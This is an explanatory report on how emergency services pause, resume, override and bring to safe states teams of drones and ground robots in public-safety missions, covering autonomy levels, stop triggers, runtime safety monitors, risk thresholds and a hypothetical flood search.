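# Pausing, resuming and overriding autonomous robot teams when public-safety missions become unsafe

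## Robot teams in emergency work, and what it means to stop one

A robot team in emergency work is a group of drones and ground robots that search, film, take measurements or fight fire in a single operation under human direction. Fire, police and rescue services use them to look at a place before people go in, and to work where people might not survive. Software now does much of the flying and a little of the driving, which makes a team harder to stop than a single remote-controlled machine. When the wind rises or a helicopter needs the airspace, somebody has to stop several moving machines at once, put each where it can do no harm, and save what they have found. The work then has to restart, often with fewer robots.

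### Who does the flying and the driving

The "drone as first responder", a police drone that waits on a roof and flies to an emergency call ahead of the officers, has spread quickly in the United States. An agency needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air regulator, to fly a drone beyond its pilot's sight. A list of waivers that the digital-rights group EFF obtained under freedom-of-information law shows that over 1,000 public safety agencies received one between April 2025 and February 2026, more than in the seven years before. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, describes every agency on the list as close to having a working programme. That may overstate their readiness. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a technology brief for police managers written after the FAA sped up its waivers in April 2025, estimated that 1,700 agencies had drones of some kind but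 only several dozen ran such a programme. More have started since, including a joint programme that Tucson's police and fire departments launched in December 2026, according to FireRescue1's *Ariz. city launches 'Drone as First Responder' program for emergency calls* (2026). The departments expect a drone on scene within two to three minutes.

How much of this is autonomous depends on the part of the flight. CJTTEC lists three ways to launch: a pilot on the roof does it by hand, a pilot in a distant control room does it, or a signal such as a gunshot detector's alarm launches the drone with little human involvement. Police in Miami Beach fly mostly by hand, because the city is cramped and the pilots work closely with officers on the street, while police in Redmond, Washington, fly mainly on autopilot. In Dallas the docks are on eight fire stations, and police pilots read the incoming emergency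 calls and decide on each launch; Police1's *Inside Dallas PD's Drone as First Responder program* reports more than 2,000 incidents since May 2026. Fernández's *Called 911?* reports that New York's police drones fly autonomously to selected priority calls. According to Reyes's *'Keep our community safe'*, Orlando's 11 drones can lock on to coordinates and follow a vehicle without help, but pilots also steer them with a keyboard or a game controller.

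Software commonly flies the drone from its dock to the address, while a person chooses which call to answer and usually controls the drone at the scene. "Autonomous" therefore refers mostly to the transit. Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* notes that the FAA is still working out its approach to one pilot controlling several drones. A large fleet is therefore not yet a team. Cincinnati had 25 drones covering roughly 90% of the city by March 2026, but they answer separate calls.

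Fire departments come closer to using robots as a team, but with far less autonomy in practice. The Fire Department of New York City (FDNY) uses drones at every second-alarm fire (one that needs more crews than the first call brought) or larger, according to the International Fire and Safety Journal's *FDNY expands autonomous drone technology for emergency response in New York City*. In 2025 a deputy mayor announced a plan for drones on firehouse roofs that would launch automatically in response to emergency calls. Newsday asked the department for a timeline and budget for expanding its drone work and got no immediate answer.

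New York first used air and ground robots together in April 2023, when a parking garage collapsed in lower Manhattan. The building was too unstable for people to enter, so the fire department sent in a four-legged "robot dog" while drones flew around the site. The NYC Mayor's Office (2023) credited the robots with confirming that nobody else was trapped inside. Newsday's *FDNY deploys new search-and-rescue tool* describes a firefighter on the sidewalk controlling the robot dog, which was not navigating on its own. It also describes a video in which the robot starts to climb the rubble and falls onto its side. Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University who has taken robots to more than 30 emergencies, told Newsday that there was no established playbook for using legged robots in such work.

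These robots are rarely used in emergencies. WABC's *How FDNY is using robots in firefighting* (2026) reported in February that the garage was the only emergency where they had been used. In March, the FDNY's Mike Leo told a conference about a second, a leak in a 24-inch steam main near Grand Central. A robot dog approached the pipe and took thermal readings that helped repair crews order the right parts. McNabb's *FDNY Explores Convergence of Robotics for Public Safety Operations* (2026) gives no date for the leak. Either the leak happened in the weeks between the two reports, or one of them is wrong.

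The Los Angeles fire department used a firefighting robot on hotspots in a burning tunnel full of debris, with about 35 firefighters at the scene, according to CBS News' *LAFD crews in Sepulveda Basin use firefighting robot to extinguish blaze*. Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026) explains that the department values such machines mainly for keeping crews out of places that might kill them. A robot doesn't need autonomy to provide that benefit. The New York police describe their ground robots as remote controlled in the title of their policy, the NYPD's *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026).

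### From remote driving to full autonomy

Control of a robot team ranges from a person steering every movement to software choosing the tasks, dividing them among the robots and carrying them out without needing human supervision. In *directed autonomy*, which falls between the two, the robots plan and act for themselves, while a person sets priorities or assigns some of the tasks.

The idea of grading this range goes back to 1978, when the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles. At the lowest level, the human makes every decision. At the highest, the computer decides, acts, and informs the human only if its program determines that the human should be told. The middle levels matter most for stopping a robot. At level five, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level six, it announces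 the action and goes ahead unless the human stops it in time. If a supervisor is looking at another screen and doesn't respond, the robot waits at level five but proceeds at level six.

The scale grades one decision by one machine, and a team rarely operates at a single level. A drone may hold its height without human input, propose its next search area for approval, and wait for a person to fly it close to a window. Asking who makes each decision and who can reverse it is more useful than assigning the whole team a level.

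*Experiments Toward the Application of Multi-Robot Systems to Disaster-Relief Scenarios* (Gregory, Fink and colleagues, 2015) describes a 2014 US Army Research Laboratory field trial that used directed autonomy. Two ground robots were sent through a training site to inspect set locations and find a missing person by a radio signal. The operator marked goals and safe points on a map laid over a satellite picture, and the robots found their own way between them. This usually worked along a road, even over long distances. In a grassy field, however, the laser scanner could register single blades of grass as obstacles, and the navigation software then found no path. Gregory and colleagues did not treat such a failure as fatal, because they assumed that a robot could fall back to a known safe place. They also expected patchy radio contact, so a robot would have to come back into range to deliver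 its findings. Although the hardware is twelve years old, both assumptions matter for any stop, because a robot needs somewhere safe to go and may never receive the order to go there.

### Who is in command

Emergency services organise a large operation under *incident command*. One person, the *incident commander*, is in charge of all crews, vehicles, aircraft and robots. Everyone else reports to and takes orders from a single superior, so that a fire captain and a police sergeant do not send the same crew in two directions.

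Robots join the chain of command as one more unit. In the FDNY's robotics team, as McNabb describes it, an officer leads the team, interprets the incoming data and reports to the incident commander. An operator controls the machine, an assistant monitors safety, and a data specialist manages the feeds and recordings. In this report, the *supervisor* is the person who directs the robot team during the mission. The FDNY's officer comes closest to that role.

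Either the supervisor or the incident commander may have a reason to stop the robots. The supervisor sees battery levels and wind readings. The incident commander knows that a helicopter is on its way, or that a crew is about to enter a building, but may know little about what the robots are doing. A good stopping procedure has to let either of them stop the robots without waiting for the other.

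### A flood search with eight robots

In a hypothetical but plausible case, a river has flooded part of a town, and the rescue service has divided the district into 24 cells and sent a robot team to look for people. Drones did related work after Hurricane Helene, when they flew from rooftop docks in Asheville, North Carolina, to support search and rescue and survey damaged infrastructure, according to CJTTEC.

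| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Robots | six drones, two ground robots |
| Search area | 24 cells |
| People in charge | one supervisor, one incident commander |
| Drone airspeed | 15 m/s |
| Drone braking | 5 m/s² |
| Drone flight time | 30 minutes |
| Gust limit | 12 m/s |

Airspeed is speed relative to the air, so a drone's speed over the ground depends on the wind. In still air, a drone with an airspeed of 15 m/s and a 30-minute battery can fly 27 km on a full charge, and it stops from full speed in 3 seconds and 22.5 metres. Against a headwind of 12 m/s, it moves at only 3 m/s over the ground, so each kilometre of the way home takes five and a half minutes instead of 67 seconds.

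The gusts rise towards 12 m/s, and a rescue helicopter needs the airspace to lift people off a roof. Some drones can detect aircraft themselves. Those in Yonkers, New York, detect air traffic within three miles, according to White Plains CNR's *YONKERS POLICE INTRODUCE DRONE PATROLS IN THE AIR* (2026). A helicopter at 60 m/s covers that distance in about 80 seconds, which gives one supervisor little time to move six drones out of the way by hand.

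### The vocabulary of stopping

A *trigger* is the measured condition or human order that starts a stop. In the flood search, a gust reading of 12 m/s and the commander's call about the helicopter are both triggers. The helicopter requires a *single-robot interrupt*, which stops only chosen robots (here, the drones in its path). If the commander loses track of the rescue boats and wants nothing moving near them, the supervisor needs a *whole-team interrupt*, which stops all eight robots. Each robot that stops must reach a *safe state*, which is hovering, landed, parked or withdrawn, depending on the machine and the danger.

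News reports about real deployments focus on the robots' arrival and seldom describe a stop, so most of the incidents used here to explain the remaining terms come from the flood search.

To *suspend* a task is to halt it so that it can continue later. For example, a drone has searched half of a cell when the helicopter approaches. The supervisor suspends the search, the drone withdraws, and the software records which half is done and keeps the cell on the list.

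To *resume* is to continue a suspended task after checking that it is still possible and still wanted. By the time the helicopter leaves, the drone has less charge and a boat crew may have searched the other half of the cell, so the drone should not continue from where it stopped without this check.

An *abort* ends a task for good, after any necessary clean-up. For example, if the front wall of a house falls while a ground robot is on its way in, the supervisor aborts the task and the robot backs out so that it does not block the doorway. A robot that topples, as the FDNY's did in the garage, leaves its task in no defined condition. This is neither a suspension nor an abort, and a person still has to decide whether the work is on hold or over.

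An *override* is a human order that replaces what the robots' own software would do. For example, CJTTEC describes how police staff redirect a drone in mid-flight when a more urgent call comes in. In the flood, the software is about to send a drone to the next cell when a boat crew radios that someone is shouting from an attic, so the supervisor takes the controls and flies the drone there. *Hand-back* is the return of control to the software afterwards.

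In *reassignment*, software or a person gives a robot's unfinished task to another robot. For example, if a drone returns with a low battery and a quarter of its cell unsearched, another drone searches the rest. Police departments already do a simple version of this with control software from the drone maker Skydio that can swap one drone for another without interrupting the watch over a scene.

All of this depends on orders reaching the robots. A ground robot that drives behind a concrete wall may lose radio contact with its supervisor, which is called a *lost link*. It can then follow only the instructions already stored on it.

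### Why stopping is not automatically safe

Stopping a robot team can endanger the people it is searching for. In the flood, nobody looks for the person in the attic while the drones are suspended. The pause also shortens the search that follows. Six drones with 30 minutes of flight time each have 180 drone-minutes between them. If hovering drains the battery about as fast as flying does, a five-minute hover by all six uses 30 of those, a sixth of the total. Hovering drones also remain in the helicopter's way. Landing them clears the air, but a drone that lands at random in a flooded street is probably lost.

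The same goes for police work. In Dallas, a caller reported a man in the street waving a gun. The drone pilot saw that he was holding a cellphone and told the officers, who switched off their lights and sirens and approached more deliberately. If a gust warning had forced the drone to return before the pilot saw the phone, the officers would have arrived expecting a gunman.

Fire is the harshest case. Hyundai has built a firefighting robot with South Korea's National Fire Agency that sprays a curtain of water around itself, according to Fox News' *Robot firefighters enter burning buildings first*. The water lets it keep working in surroundings of nearly 1,500 degrees Fahrenheit (about 815 °C). A stop command that cut the pump along with the wheels would remove that protection and leave the robot in the heat. The robot also trails a glowing hose that firefighters can follow out through the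 smoke, so if it halts in a narrow corridor, it may block the route it was marking. The safe order for this robot is probably to keep spraying and reverse rather than stop.

Continuing is also dangerous, since a drone that comes down in a 14 m/s gust can hit a rescuer, and one that strays into the helicopter's path can kill everyone aboard. The supervisor therefore needs to know how bad conditions must get before stopping does less harm than continuing, and to know this early enough for the drones to fly back against the wind.

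## Deciding that conditions have become unsafe

No single person or sensor covers everything that can endanger a robot team. The main triggers fall into nine groups.

| Trigger | Equipment that can detect it | People who can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | wind sensor, weather station, the drone's own drift and tilt | pilots, crews on the ground |
| Heat and structure | temperature sensor, thermal camera | firefighters, structural engineers |
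| Crewed aircraft nearby | air-traffic receiver, radar | aircrews, whoever coordinates the airspace |
| People too close | cameras, laser scanner | crews at the scene |
| Low energy | battery monitor | supervisor, from the display |
| Faults | self-tests of motors, battery and computer | supervisor, from odd behaviour |
| Bad positioning | cross-checks against cameras or nearby drones | supervisor, when the map contradicts the video |
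| Lost link | timers at both ends that notice missing messages | supervisor |
| Human order | none needed | supervisor, incident commander, airspace coordinator |

Equipment monitors a robot's own condition well, but people are often better at judging whether its surroundings are safe. A thermal camera can show that a wall is hot, but a firefighter who hears the roof creak will probably be the first to realize that the roof is about to fall. A person can also order a stop without a measurement to support it. If the incident commander does so, the robots should stop, and the supervisor can ask for the reason afterwards.

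A false position is hard to detect because all of a drone's other readings can look normal. Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Partner Project*, staged such a case with three search-and-rescue drones from SESAME, an EU research project on dependable robot teams. False messages pulled one drone off its search path. Software monitoring the network traffic flagged the attack immediately, and another drone helped the affected one land without GPS. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a narrower safeguard that has flown on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. It warns of a dangerous mode change, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal, before the change happens.

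### Fixed limits, and why a battery rule fails

The simplest way to detect danger is a fixed limit, such as the 12 m/s gust limit in the flood search. An engineer picks a quantity that the robot can measure and sets the limit somewhat below the dangerous level. The software checks every reading and raises the trigger when one crosses the limit. Such a limit is easy to understand and test, and it works well when one quantity is enough to show whether conditions are safe.

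Battery charge alone can't show whether a drone can get home, because the energy it needs depends on the distance and the wind. Suppose a flood drone is 4.5 km from base and is set to return when 20% of its charge remains, which is enough for 6 minutes of flight. The time it takes to get home is the distance divided by its ground speed, which is its airspeed of 15 m/s minus the headwind.

| Headwind | Speed over the ground | Time to fly 4.5 km | Share of a full battery |
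|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 15 m/s | 5 min | 17% |
| 5 m/s | 10 m/s | 7.5 min | 25% |
| 10 m/s | 5 m/s | 15 min | 50% |
| 12 m/s | 3 m/s | 25 min | 83% |

In still air the drone lands with a minute to spare. Against a 10 m/s headwind it covers 1.8 km in its 6 minutes and comes down 2.7 km short of base, probably in the water. There is no warning of this on the flight out, because the same wind is then behind the drone, which flies at 25 m/s over the ground and reaches its cell in three minutes.

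A 50% reserve would be just enough to get the drone home in that wind, but on a calm day it would waste 10 minutes of flight, a third of the battery. A better rule is for the drone to recalculate the journey home throughout the flight. It turns back when its remaining flight time falls to the time needed to get home against the strongest likely headwind, plus the time until the next check, plus a margin for landing. This assumes that the battery drains at a steady rate. A cold or ageing battery may not, so the margin has to cover that too.

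Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, built a rule of this form for a surveillance drone. Their software takes the current charge, subtracts the most the drone could use before the monitor can act, and orders a landing if the rest might not cover the descent. The drone lands wherever it is, which isn't safe over a flooded street, so the flood team's rule has to check for enough charge to fly home instead. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends the idea to whole missions by checking whether a command leaves a car enough budget to complete its route.

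### Estimating risk during the mission

Software can combine several readings into one running estimate of the chance of failure, instead of comparing each reading with its own limit. *SafeDrones* (Aslansefat, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2022) does this with a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces an outcome to avoid (here the loss of the drone) back to the failures that could cause it. The paper's simplified tree has three branches, for the battery, the propulsion system and the processor.

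The battery branch uses a *Markov model*, which lists the conditions a part can be in and the rate at which it moves from one to another. The model divides the charge into four levels, with failure more likely at lower levels. The processor branch uses the Arrhenius equation, which relates temperature to wear. With the paper's values, a processor that should last 1,000 hours at 29 °C would last about 190 hours at 80 °C. Every second, the software reads the charge and temperature, updates each branch and combines them into one probability of failure for the whole drone.

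Aslansefat and colleagues tested this with one drone that looked for power-line poles from a height of 50 metres. Without faults, the flight took 750 seconds and the estimate stayed below 0.9, their threshold for an emergency landing. They then simulated a battery drop from 80% to 40% at 250 seconds and a processor that started to overheat at 400 seconds. The estimate passed 0.9 at 500 seconds, which would have ended the flight early and left the remaining poles to another drone.

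The SESAME project compared the same method with a fixed response. One of three drones again lost half its charge at 250 seconds. Under the fixed response, it went back immediately for a new battery, which took an estimated 60 seconds. With the running estimate, it continued until the probability of failure reached 0.9 at about 510 seconds, by which time it had finished its work. Nikolaou and colleagues report that the drone was available about 91% of the time with the running estimate, compared with 80% with the immediate return.

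This shows that the estimate kept the drone working longer, but it is weak evidence that doing so was safe. Availability increases with flying time, so a drone that ignored every warning would have high availability until it crashed. Read literally, a threshold of 0.9 also lets the drone fly until failure is nine times as likely as success, though 0.9 may not be the chance that the drone will fall in the next few minutes. Aslansefat and colleagues assume a mission of "about 800h" for a flight of 750 seconds, which rules out that reading unless the figure is a misprint. They also assume a perfect monitoring system and leave the choice of threshold to safety experts.

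The failure estimate has another gap in the flood search, because its model does not include the distance home. A drone with 40% of its charge has 12 minutes left. If it is 4.5 km from base, it can easily return in still air but can no longer reach base against a 10 m/s headwind. The failure estimate would still be below 0.9 then, so a team that uses such estimates also needs the return calculation.

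A fault in one robot can also disrupt the plans of the others. *An Alert-Generation Framework for Improving Resiliency in Human-Supervised, Multi-Agent Teams* (Al-Hussaini, Gregory and colleagues, 2019) describes software that addresses this problem for disaster teams that are often out of radio contact. The software uses each robot's latest report to simulate the rest of the mission many times, and alerts the supervisor when the share of runs with an unwanted event passes a chosen threshold. In one example, a disabled robot cut another's chance of keeping a planned meeting by up to 41%, depending on where and when the first robot failed.

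Estimating the probability of a rare event by ordinary simulation takes many runs. In 20,000 runs, a robot got stuck in a loop of failed rescue attempts with a probability of 0.00015, or three occurrences. The software can also force the events that lead to the loop and then correct for their rarity, which gave an estimate of 0.00013 from 500 runs. The paper puts the reduction at a factor of at least 100, but it also gives 14,000 as the number of runs ordinary simulation needs, which makes the factor 28.

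### A simple monitor that can take control

*Runtime assurance* does not require an estimate of how likely a fault is. Engineers leave the complex controller in charge, although nobody can prove that it is safe, and add a backup controller that is slower but simple enough to verify. A small monitor, which they also verify, switches between them. In SOTER the cycle has five steps:

1. The complex controller flies the drone.
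2. At a fixed interval, the monitor reads the drone's position and speed.
3. The monitor calculates whether any possible command could take the drone out of the safe region within the next two intervals.
4. If one could, the monitor switches to the backup controller.
5. The backup steers the drone into a smaller, safer region, and the monitor then gives control back to the complex controller.

With a longer interval between checks, the drone must switch controllers farther from a wall. If the monitor checks every 150 milliseconds, a flood drone at 15 m/s covers 4.5 metres in two intervals and needs another 22.5 metres to brake, so it must switch at least 27 metres from a wall. With one check per second, that distance grows to 52.5 metres, and the drone could hardly use its complex controller in a narrow street.

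Desai and colleagues timed a drone on a short course. With the complex controller alone, the drone took 10 seconds but could hit obstacles. It took 24 seconds with the backup alone and 14 with the two combined. They then simulated 104 hours of flight, about 1,505 km, in a model city. The backup took over and prevented a possible failure 109 times, and the complex controller was in control more than 96% of the time.

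The drone also crashed 34 times. Each time, the monitor had ordered the switch, but the computer did not start the backup in time. The backup was therefore late in 31% of switches if the 109 takeovers include these crashes, or 24% if they do not. Desai and colleagues believe that an operating system with guaranteed timing would prevent this. That is plausible, but the proof assumes that the backup starts on time. The case study also had no wind and only stationary obstacles in known places, and the monitor relied on the drone's reported position. A false position of the kind staged in SESAME would cause errors in the monitor as well as the rest of the system.

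The monitor has to be extremely reliable if the complex part often fails. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) calculates this for a flight computer that fails once in 10,000 hours. To keep dangerous failures below one in 10 million hours, the monitor must catch more than 99.91% of the computer's failures. If the computer fails only once in a million hours, 91% is enough. These are design calculations based on assumed failure rates.

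Recent work mostly tries to make the backup less disruptive. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) blend the normal and backup commands instead of switching abruptly between them. Their software continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began its backup manoeuvre now. As the aircraft nears the point where that manoeuvre would no longer keep it within its limits, the software gives the backup commands more weight. They tested it on a modified F-16 with a human pilot, in 14 scenarios over five flights. The pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, acceleration and permitted area, and the software kept the aircraft within them every time. These flights are much stronger evidence than a simulation, but they involved one aircraft with known limits, and robots in a team can also get in each other's way.

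*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) delays the switch to recovery for as long as is safe. In trials, a small drone flew fast past an obstacle of uncertain size. It hit the obstacle under one established method and took a wide detour under another. Under the new method, it followed the fast route until a single switch to recovery. The switch can come later when engineers can prove a larger region safe for the backup. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) enlarge that region for mobile robots by choosing among several backups as conditions change. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults.

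None of this helps with a danger that nobody has specified for the monitor. For example, the monitor can keep a drone away from a mapped wall but cannot predict that the wall will fall.

### How much risk justifies a stop

An estimate of risk is useful only with a threshold. Let p be the probability that conditions are dangerous. C_false is the cost of stopping when nothing is wrong, and C_miss is the harm that a stop would have prevented when something is. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and continuing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. It is better to stop when the second is larger, which gives

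p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a needless stop causes a loss of 1 unit and a missed danger causes a loss of 20, the threshold for stopping is a 1/21 chance of danger, or about 4.8%. In the flood, one unit might be a needless five-minute hover by all six drones. If there is a 10% chance of a dangerous gust before the next check, the expected loss is 2 units for continuing and 0.9 for stopping, so the supervisor should stop the drones. If the chance is 3%, the expected loss is 0.6 for continuing and 0.97 for stopping, so the supervisor should let them continue.

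C_miss includes only harm that stopping would prevent. For the Hyundai firefighting robot, which needs its water curtain to survive the heat, halting in the fire may prevent no harm, and in that case the formula gives no reason to halt.

A threshold of 4.8% produces many false alarms. When the estimate is exactly at the threshold, 20 of every 21 stops are needless. Frequent checks add more false alarms. Software that checks eight robots every ten seconds makes 2,880 checks an hour. If 1% of those checks raise a false alarm, the supervisor gets one about every two minutes. People who hear many false alarms tend to answer later alarms slowly or silence them, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. It is uncertain how quickly this happens to someone supervising a robot team. Al-Hussaini and colleagues left a human study and the choice of thresholds to future work.

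The effect can make a cautious threshold dangerous. A supervisor who acts on only half of the alarms may leave half of the real dangers unanswered, and a lower threshold would add more alarms to ignore. One remedy is to raise the alarm only after three bad readings in a row. With ten seconds between readings, this delays the alarm by 20 seconds. That is acceptable for a slowly draining battery, but a helicopter at 60 m/s covers 1.2 km in that time.

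Nobody can know these costs, and there is no agreed way to compare a drone that falls on a rescuer with five lost minutes for someone trapped in an attic. But choosing a threshold still implies a comparison, even when nobody discusses the costs. If the 0.9 in the SESAME test really is a probability of failure, it implies that a needless landing is nine times as bad as a missed failure, which probably nobody on the project believes.

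Rough estimates of harm are often enough to decide whether to stop. If a missed danger is between 10 and 100 times as harmful as a false stop, the robots should stop when the probability of danger exceeds a threshold somewhere between 9.1% and 1%. An estimate of 20% then means stop and 0.2% means continue, so people need to debate the ratio only when the estimate falls between 1% and 9.1%. The harms also change during a mission. Suppose a missed danger counts as 20 units of harm. If a drone is following a voice from an attic, a false stop might count as 10 units instead of 1, which raises the threshold to 33%. The incident commander should therefore set the ratio and be able to change it. The probability estimate is probably less reliable than the estimates of harm, and an error in it can matter as much.

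### When the trigger is mandatory

At wildfires, US agencies have largely removed this calculation when a drone from outside the operation appears. When crews see one, NIFC's *Interagency Aviation Mishap Response Guide UAS Insert* tells them to warn the air supervisor, nearby aircraft and people on the ground, clear the affected airspace and suspend flights there. They also call the police, then wait until the drone has left or someone has found or stopped it. In August 2026, five such drone flights grounded aircraft at the Wrights Spring Fire in Oregon, according to Magill's *If You Fly, We Can’t* (2026).

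Official descriptions differ slightly on how strict the rule is. Avitt (2026) writes in the US Forest Service's *Busy airspace* that the fire manager must shut down the airspace. The director of the Department of the Interior's wildfire service says managers "may be forced to suspend" flights (Department of the Interior, 2026). In practice, the manager seems to have more freedom over how much airspace to close than over whether to close any.

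The rule is this strict because of the harm a collision can do. In January 2025 a small drone hit a water-dropping aircraft over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles and left a 3-by-6-inch hole in its wing. The aircraft landed safely, but Avitt explains that a drone could also disable an engine or come through the windscreen. If a fatal crash is 10,000 times as bad as a pause, the threshold falls to 0.01%. Nobody can estimate a probability that finely during a fire, so it makes sense to treat any sighting as enough reason to pause.

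The rule still takes a lot of flying time away from firefighting. Avitt reports 218 drone sightings over active wildfires in 2025, 184 of them at the Palisades and Eaton fires, and pauses of up to 15 minutes. If every sighting had caused a separate 15-minute pause, aircraft would have lost about 54 hours. The true figure is uncertain, partly because agencies count differently. AVweb's *Drones Ground Arkansas Firefighting Aircraft* gives the Interior Department's total for 2025 as 53 incursions, of which 44 directly interfered with operations. A Forest Service official told Avitt that the real number of intrusions was probably higher than reported, because people and equipment do not detect them all.

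A rescue service's own robots come under a different rule with the same purpose. The National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG) publishes shared standards for US fire agencies, though each agency decides whether to adopt them. NWCG (2024) requires drone pilots to get approval from the incident commander and clearance from the air supervisor, monitor the radio and give way to all crewed aircraft. It also tells them not to fly if they cannot communicate with crews in the air and on the ground. The smaller drones that work near the fire carry no transponder, the device that reports an aircraft's position, so a helicopter pilot cannot rely on instruments to avoid them. The Forest Service's own drone flights on active incidents grew about 26-fold from 2019 to 2025, which makes it more important to keep drones and crewed aircraft apart.

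In the flood search, the commander's call about the helicopter should work in the same way. The drones in its path give way at once, even if one of them is following a voice from an attic. The supervisor gains most from hearing early, because a radio call when the helicopter is still 15 km away gives more than four minutes of warning, compared with 80 seconds if a drone has to detect the helicopter itself.

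## Bringing every robot to a safe state

A drone 4.5 km from base needs five minutes to fly home in still air, so it can't get back in time even with four minutes' warning of the helicopter. It has to clear the airspace another way, perhaps by landing on a roof or moving aside. One supervisor can't work this out for eight robots in four minutes, so the rescue service has to choose a safe state for each robot and each kind of danger beforehand, and make sure that the order to enter it gets through.

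### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power. The definitions, which the motor maker JVL quotes in a product manual, fit wheeled robots well but drones less well.

| Category | What happens | A wheeled robot | A drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | Its brakes clamp, or it rolls if it has none | It falls |
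| 1 | The machine stops under control, then the power goes off | It brakes and parks | It lands and its motors stop |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and the power stays on | It brakes and holds its place with its motors | It hovers |

Category 0 is the crudest stop and the most dependable because it doesn't depend on the motion-control software, so it can be used when the controller can't be relied on to stop the robot. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that the company's factory arms may leave their programmed path during such a stop because each joint brakes as fast as it can. An arm stops this way when it exceeds a safety limit or when the safety-related part of its controller has a fault.

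Cutting power usually works well on a wheeled robot, because many have brakes that a spring closes as soon as the current stops. A wheeled robot without such brakes may roll down a slope, and a legged robot will probably collapse where it stands.

Cutting the power to a drone's motors in flight is dangerous. Suppose a flood drone is flying at a height of 60 metres and its full speed of 15 m/s when its motors stop. If we ignore air resistance, it hits the ground three and a half seconds later at about 37 m/s, having travelled some 52 metres horizontally. With its motors running, it could have stopped in 22.5 metres, less than half that distance.

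A second standard, ISO 13850, covers the emergency stop, the red button on almost every factory machine. The button must override all other functions without creating new dangers, and releasing it must not restart the machine. An emergency stop normally uses category 0 or 1, and ABB's *Safety manual for robot* lets the installer choose between them. According to *Stop Category*, a guide from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, category 2 may not be used for an emergency stop. This restriction makes sense in a factory, where a motor that still has power might start again by itself.

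On this reading, a hovering drone has not made an emergency stop. But cutting power immediately, the category the rule favours most strongly for a press or a conveyor, would make a drone fall, and it could hit someone. The nearest equivalent for a drone is category 1, in which it lands and then its motors stop. Hovering is at best a step towards that. A whole-team button should therefore send a general order to stop, which each robot carries out in the way that suits its body and position.

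A drone still needs a way to cut its motors for the rare case when everything else has failed. In July 2023 a light show with 500 drones went wrong over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne, and the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the national accident investigator, examined it in *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025). One drone flew away from the swarm, and the copilot shut down its motors with a kill switch. Any other drone that crossed the boundary of the permitted area tried to fly back, and its motors stopped automatically if it stayed outside.

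Both measures are reasonable over water if a large enough area is clear of people. The operator's rules required 70 metres between the boundary and the public for drones flying at about 120 metres. The pilot left 47 to 54 metres between the boundary and a public jetty. ATSB calculated that the gap should have been more than 100 metres at twice the drones' wind limit, which the wind exceeded that evening. Nobody was hurt. A flood team has no such clear area, because the people it is looking for could be anywhere below.

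### Hover, land, return, withdraw or freeze

Hovering can be unsafe for a drone in strong wind, even though it seems to keep every option open. At Docklands, a swarm of 500 drones had a wind limit of 8 m/s, but the wind rose to 18.5 m/s as they moved out over the harbour. The pilot saw errors piling up on the screen and ordered all the drones to hold their positions. Even at full power, their motors could not hold them in place and keep them up at the same time. Most sank slowly into the harbour, still in hover mode, and the operator lost 427 drones in total.

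Returning them all might not have gone much better. The drones flew as little as 1.5 metres apart and had no sensors to avoid each other, so recalling the whole swarm was likely to cause many collisions. The best chance to land them safely had probably come about half a minute earlier, when they were still above the launch site and the wind was only just over their limit. Once they had left the site, landing would have put them in the harbour. After the accident, the operator added several points in the launch sequence where the crew must decide whether to continue. A rescue service could similarly ask where a drone would land on the other side before sending it across open water.

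The battery also limits hovering. Suppose a flood drone has flown for 20 minutes of its 30 and needs 5 to get back. It can hover for at most 5 minutes, with nothing spare for the landing. If the helicopter needs 8 minutes to lift people off a roof, the drone can't wait in the air. It can instead land on a flat roof and turn off its motors, which uses very little charge and lets it take off again with most of its 10 minutes left. Landing is therefore better than hovering for any pause longer than a few minutes, as long as there is somewhere to land.

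Against the 10 m/s headwind, the same drone needs 15 minutes to get home but can fly for only 10, so it must land somewhere else. Flying across the wind at about 11 m/s over the ground, it could reach a landing place 6.7 km away. Flying downwind at 25 m/s, it could in theory go 15 km. If its base were its only stored destination, it would fly into the wind until it fell, even though it could have reached plenty of dry roofs downwind.

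In the table below, *return* means going back to base, *withdraw* means leaving the danger area for somewhere nearer than base, and *freeze* means stopping immediately on the ground and staying there with the power on. The entries are starting points for the flood team, and some are debatable.

| Danger | Drones | Ground robots |
|---|---|---|
| Gusts near the limit | Return if the charge allows, otherwise land at a prepared place | Carry on, unless debris is blowing about |
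| Helicopter approaching | Withdraw sideways and land | Carry on, away from the spot where it will lower people |
| Low battery | Return, or land while there is still a choice of places | Park where it blocks nobody |
| Fire or a weak building | Withdraw | Withdraw, with any cooling water still running |
| Rising water | No change | Withdraw to higher ground |
| Person too close | Hover or back away, but do not descend | Freeze |
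| False position | Hold by camera, then land with help | Freeze |
| Failing motor | Land at once | Freeze |
| Lost link | Hover briefly, then return at a height of its own | Back up to where it last had contact |

No single safe state works for every row of the table. A ground robot should freeze if a person is in front of it, but not if it is in rising water. A drone with a failing motor should come down immediately, unless a rescuer is directly below, in which case it should use its remaining control to come down elsewhere. Similarly, roboticists Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts of Queensland University of Technology write in ScienceAlert that the nearest landing site for an aircraft in a city is not always the safest.

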